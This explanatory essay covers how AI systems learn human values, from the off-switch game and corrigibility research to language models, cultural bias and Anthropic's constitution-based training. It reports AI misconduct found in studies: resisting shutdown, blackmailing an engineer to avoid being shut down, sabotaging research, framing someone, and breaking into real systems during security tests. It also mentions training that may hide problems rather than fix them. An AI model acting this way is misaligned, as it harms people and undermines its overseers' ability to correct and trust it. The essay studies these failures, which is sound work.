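Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, consider a person who gives a robot a series of orders. A self-driving car should let its owner take over if she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot has an accurate model of the person, working out what the person wants does at least as well, on average, as obeying every order. Complete obedience is the best policy only if the person never makes a mistake. In the simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best.

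The results change if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a car's model of its owner includes only speed and cost. Route A is quick and cheap, route C is slow and expensive, and route B is in between on both. The owner orders the car to take B because A cuts through a cemetery. No weighting of speed and cost makes B better than both A and C, so the car treats the order as a mistake and takes A.

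This is a serious problem for the claim that the basics are enough. A machine that knew only the shared core would tend to treat orders protecting anything else as mistakes, so it would be least willing to accept correction about the things it was most likely to damage.

Milli and colleagues suggest giving the robot too many possible concerns rather than too few, because irrelevant ones make it more obedient and it still does better than a robot that obeys blindly. They add that a robot that adopts whichever preferences best explain its orders so far should nearly always obey the first one. If it can't explain that order, its model is probably missing something, and it should fall back on obedience.

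Later critics have focused on what happens when the robot's model is wrong. In 2018 Ryan Carey constructed cases in which errors in the model removed the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. Yudkowsky has described a related problem, which he calls fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned all it can from people, it has no reason to keep consulting them. If its model did not allow for what they really value, it will by then be confident of the wrong answer.

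Other critics question the assumptions about what people and machines know. In 2024 Andrew Garber and colleagues studied a version of the game in which the robot can see things the person can't. They found that the robot's best policy is sometimes to avoid being switched off, even when the person is perfectly rational. Sven Neth argued in 2025 that a machine might not value learning what people want, or might not expect their decisions to reveal it.

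Designers could instead try to make a machine accept being switched off regardless of what it believes about people's values. Soares and colleagues tried this in 2015 by adjusting the machine's utility function. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

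## What language models have learned about human values

The robot in the off-switch game learns what a person wants only from that person's veto. Russell expected real machines to learn far more from books, films and the web, which record what people did and how others reacted. Developers have since trained language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on much of that record. These models are the closest thing to a large-scale test of his idea, though nobody built them to follow his three principles.

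### How the training differs from inverse reinforcement learning

A language model first learns to predict text. For each passage, it gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and its developers adjust it to make the real one more probable. The number they try to reduce is

loss = −log P(next word | the words before it)

Suppose a passage reads "The cook yelped and dropped the pan, because she had forgotten her", and the next word is "glove". A model that gives "glove" a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, and one that gives it 0.5 has a loss of 0.7. To predict sentences like this well, a model has to learn something about hot pans and what makes people yelp.

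Unlike inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), training a text predictor doesn't require inferring a reward function. The predictor only has to reproduce people's behaviour, in this case their writing. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, it learns the policy without having to separate the planner from the reward function.

In the sentence about the cook, the writer calls leaving off the glove a mistake, a judgement that a video of the kitchen lacks. Books are full of excuses, regrets and accusations, which express the standards people use to interpret one another. A model can learn to apply those standards much as people do. This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, in which words count as more behaviour, and somebody still has to decide that people's verdicts about mistakes deserve trust. But supplying the missing assumptions this way is much easier than writing them out by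 hand.

The next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is closer to IRL, because developers use the noisily rational rule to infer a reward function from people's choices between answers. However, these people are judging answers rather than running their own lives, so they can reward advice for sounding kind without finding out whether it helped. Developers then treat the inferred scores as the goal of training, whereas Russell's machine would remain uncertain about what people want and keep looking for evidence.

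### How well models predict people's judgements

Language models have been good at predicting average moral opinion for some time. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95.

Predicting a group's average answer is easier than predicting one person's answers. In a 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The model matched about 69% of each person's answers to a standard social survey. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answers only 81% of the time, so the model was about 85% as accurate as they were at reproducing their original answers.

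A 2025 project by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues was less encouraging. They built "digital twins" of Americans who had each answered about 500 questions, then compared each twin's answers with the real person's in 19 new studies. The correlation averaged only about 0.2.

These results are more compatible than they look. If 70% of people give the same answer to a question, a model that always gives that answer will be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about any of them. That accuracy doesn't count towards a correlation across people, which measures only how well the model can tell who differs from whom. The models could make a good first guess about a stranger but were much worse at estimating how a particular person differed from that guess. This supports the weak version of the shared-values hypothesis and, like the systems that build user models from people's computer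 activity, suggests that a machine still needs evidence about the individual.

Training on people's choices also helps with prediction. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' specialised models did in almost every experiment. But predicting a gambler's inconsistent bets doesn't show which bet the gambler really wanted.

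A model's advice can also differ from what people would say. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared several models' responses to moral dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models' advice favoured doing nothing more strongly than people's answers did. In a second study, with 474 people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The researchers compared models with and without chatbot training and concluded that this training was the likely cause. A model may therefore have learned people's opinions from text, then learned to give different ones during chatbot training.

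Models have also failed to apply what they could explain. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot about human dignity. One question described a policeman in nineteenth-century South Africa ordering an Indian man off the pavement, and asked whether this violated the man's dignity. All three chatbots recognised the problem and answered two other direct questions about dignity well. The researchers then gave them four scenarios in which a value was at stake but the question didn't mention it. Of the 12 results, nine were failures, two were mixed and one was a success.

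Those chatbots date from 2023 and early 2024 and were tested on only seven prompts, so their failure rate is weak evidence about current models. The distinction is still useful, because the owner of Russell's dinner-making robot wouldn't have asked it whether cats have dignity. The robot would have had to take the cat's value into account without being asked, while it was looking for protein.

### Whose values the answers reflect

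People have written down conflicting values, and a good text predictor must be able to continue both *The Birth of a Nation* and the reviews that condemned it. When a chatbot gives a single answer, it has to favour some of those values over others.

Early surveys consistently found that language models' answers resembled those of some groups more than others. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues reported that models trained on human ratings gave poll answers closest to those of liberal, well-educated Americans. The same year, Mohammad Atari and colleagues found that a GPT model's answers were less similar to people's answers in countries that were culturally more distant from the United States.

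A much larger study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), compared 21 models with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. The researchers, most of them at Meta, prepared answers to 60 everyday requests. Each participant saw 20 of the requests in a local language and, for each request, chose among a balanced answer, two answers expressing opposite values, and an ordinary answer from Meta's model Llama 3.3.

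The analysis used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. For instance, if someone tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss, a traditional answer might wish them strength from their faith, and a secular one might say that healing takes time.

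In all five countries, people's scores were spread widely around the middle of both scales. Almost all of the models' English answers fell in the corner that combines secular values with autonomy, and they matched only 41% of people's scores. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models leaned the same way but less strongly. In Hindi, some moved towards tradition and security.

The main analysis left out every case in which a participant chose Llama's ordinary answer, so the 41% is not the share of people who are content with chatbots. Some of the spread among people may be noise. Each participant saw only a few requests for each scale, and someone who picked answers at random would also have ended up near the middle. Neither point explains why 21 models leaned in the same direction.

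The models could produce the missing answers when asked. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers to a request in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time and one that emphasised security 30% of the time. When they instead asked for four answers representing "diverse values", without naming any, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They conclude that models have knowledge of different values, but that their default behaviour favours some of them.

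A narrow default also limits what developers can learn next, because in RLHF people usually choose between answers that models have written. Zhang and colleagues compare this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. Neither choice would reveal that preference. They found that standard training methods could not learn traditional or security-minded preferences from the usual kinds of data, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Deliberately varied answers from a single model worked much better. They used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries.

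The findings count against the strong version of the hypothesis, that one system of values fits everyone, but Russell rejects that version too. They are a bigger problem for the idea that machines can simply pool what they learn. A developer who pools people's choices between near-identical answers may find agreement that reflects the similarity of the answers rather than shared values.

### The dispute over understanding and caring

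A model that can describe everyone's values might still not serve them. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, draws an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured sex because it led to reproduction, but people who learn this don't give up contraception. Similarly, a machine could understand exactly what its designers intended and have no reason to do it.

Soares expected that an advanced system might already have the information it needed about human values. It could work out, for example, that people care more about whether a smiling figure has a brain than about the breeze nearby. The difficulty would be getting the system to use that information correctly.

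Labelled examples may not be enough to teach a machine human values. Soares retells an old story about a program that learned to detect tanks hidden in woods. It seemed to do very well, but then somebody noticed that all the photographs with tanks came from a cloudy day and the others from a sunny one, so it had learned to detect brightness. If designers label scenes of happy people as good and scenes of suffering as bad, a machine might likewise learn to value anything human-shaped that claims to be happy, including a mechanical doll, because nobody would have thought to include dolls among the bad examples.

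When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave sensible answers to most ethical questions. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this counted against earlier warnings from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger worked. Others had made a cruder argument, that MIRI expected advanced AI not to understand human values and had been wrong. Barnett explicitly rejected that reading. He separated three tasks:

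- getting a machine to understand what people value;
- obtaining a function that people can consult, which tells good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person can;
- getting a machine to care about what that function recommends.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never thought the first task was the problem, and he took no position on how hard the third would be. He thought MIRI had portrayed the second as much harder than it turned out to be. He argued that a machine that merely understood people might lie to them or stay silent, but GPT-4 would say on request whether an outcome was good or bad, with judgement approaching an average person's. Among other evidence, he cited a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares had called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction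 of AI.

The MIRI researchers replied that they had always thought most of the difficulty lay in the third task. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early. But they argued that the complexity of human values mattered because a designer would have to get something that complicated into a machine's preferences, where a small error could be disastrous. Getting it into the machine's predictions, they said, was different and easier. They also doubted that answering dilemmas as well as a person was a high enough standard for the second task, because a very powerful machine's goal has to hold up when the machine searches for whatever scores highest, and an ordinary person's judgments have never been tested that way.

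Barnett considered that standard unreasonable. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's essays had described the problem as capturing the judgements a person would make, and that Yudkowsky had said elsewhere that he wasn't asking for perfect values, only for a machine that would almost certainly not destroy everyone. A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording but stood by the substance. He wrote that many people who worried about AI around 2015 had imagined a machine that would follow a slightly flawed goal to a disastrous extreme, whereas current language models usually do what the user meant.

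Barnett seems right about the examples that made the problem famous. The robot that cooks the cat and the broom that floods the room fail because they lack ordinary background knowledge, and language models have a great deal of it. This is good evidence for the hypothesis's claims about learning. MIRI's doubt about extreme cases is also sound, because the image-recognition programs that classified ordinary photographs well also classified meaningless patterns as familiar objects.

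The dispute shows that Russell's proposal takes for granted that a designer can give a machine its purpose directly. Under his first principle, the machine's only purpose is to realise human preferences, but a language model has no place where a designer can write that purpose in. Developers have to instil it by training the model on examples, much as Soares feared, and then judge from the model's behaviour whether they succeeded.

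### Training a model to act on what it knows

Anthropic has studied cases in which this training failed. In one test, an AI agent with access to a fictional company's email reads that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the shutdown. The models often wrote beforehand that this could count as blackmail and then decided that their assigned goal was more important, so ignorance of what people think of blackmail can't explain the threats.

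Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the problem to the models' safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations and so gave Claude Sonnet 4 little guidance about acting on its own with software tools. They think the model relied instead on what it had learned from predicting text, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly. In a scenario about sabotaging research, the model misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

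If they are right, Russell's plan to have machines read everything has a side effect he didn't discuss. Stories show a machine what people value, but also how machines are supposed to behave.

Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of additional training on a language model and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount, in tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
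|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar cases in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More cases of that kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone had little effect, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Adding reasons helped much more. In the last row, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user asks whether to break a rule or avoid oversight to achieve something reasonable, and the AI gives careful advice. Training on these conversations worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases like the tests, and the model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. Training directly on cases like the tests lowered the test scores without improving the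 results of such audits, so it could have hidden the problem instead of solving it.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

The results suggest that a model can act on knowledge it already has if its training connects that knowledge to its own conduct. But they come from invented situations and mostly from older or smaller models. Kutasov and colleagues also say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests would miss. The trained models answered differently when asked what "Claude" believes than when asked what "you" believe, which suggests that a model can learn to describe a character without fully adopting it.

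Anthropic's later assessments are less optimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which some training carried over to new situations and some did not. Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to check whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that guided it. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

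In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), judged most models of the time to be pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. Both opinions are reasonable if good behaviour in familiar situations is only weak evidence of how a model will behave in unfamiliar ones.

### Why developers write constitutions

The principles Anthropic used in these experiments come from Claude's constitution, a document that describes how the model should behave and why. The most efficient training relied heavily on it. To produce the advice about dilemmas, Kutasov and colleagues divided the constitution into sections and had Claude invent a dilemma for each. Claude then drafted an answer and rewrote it to fit the relevant section as closely as possible. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. The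 experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the constitution and how much from having a second draft.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting training examples with the scoring model that Anthropic used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This worked even less well than selecting any example in which the AI had behaved acceptably. They think the scoring model was bad at recognising good behaviour in such situations. Like the Claude of that time, it had been trained mainly on ordinary conversations.

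A constitution is an explicit specification, which Russell's proposal was meant to make unnecessary. The machine that Russell imagined removing humanity to lower carbon dioxide had only its instruction. A language model has learned from millions of texts what people usually mean by "honest" or "harm", so developers can now write a constitution that leaves out obvious rules, such as not cooking the family cat, and expect the model to infer them. The constitution specifies which of the many values in those texts the model should act on.

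That selection couldn't have come from observation alone. The record contains traditional and secular advice about grief, as well as honest people and skilled liars. A model that predicts text well has to represent all of them, and nothing in the text determines which it should resemble. A constitution is one way to state openly some of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs. People can then read those assumptions and object to them, as Arnold and colleagues wanted for machines that follow norms.

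Under Russell's broad definition of behaviour, a constitution would be one more piece of evidence about human values, and a machine could discount it when people's other behaviour contradicted it. But a constitution is supposed to hold even when many users would prefer something else, such as flattery.

It also gives the people who write it a great deal of influence, which again raises Elkus's question about which humans decide. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them, then trained a model on the result. More people had a say in the principles, but Anthropic still chose whom to ask and how to turn their votes into a document.
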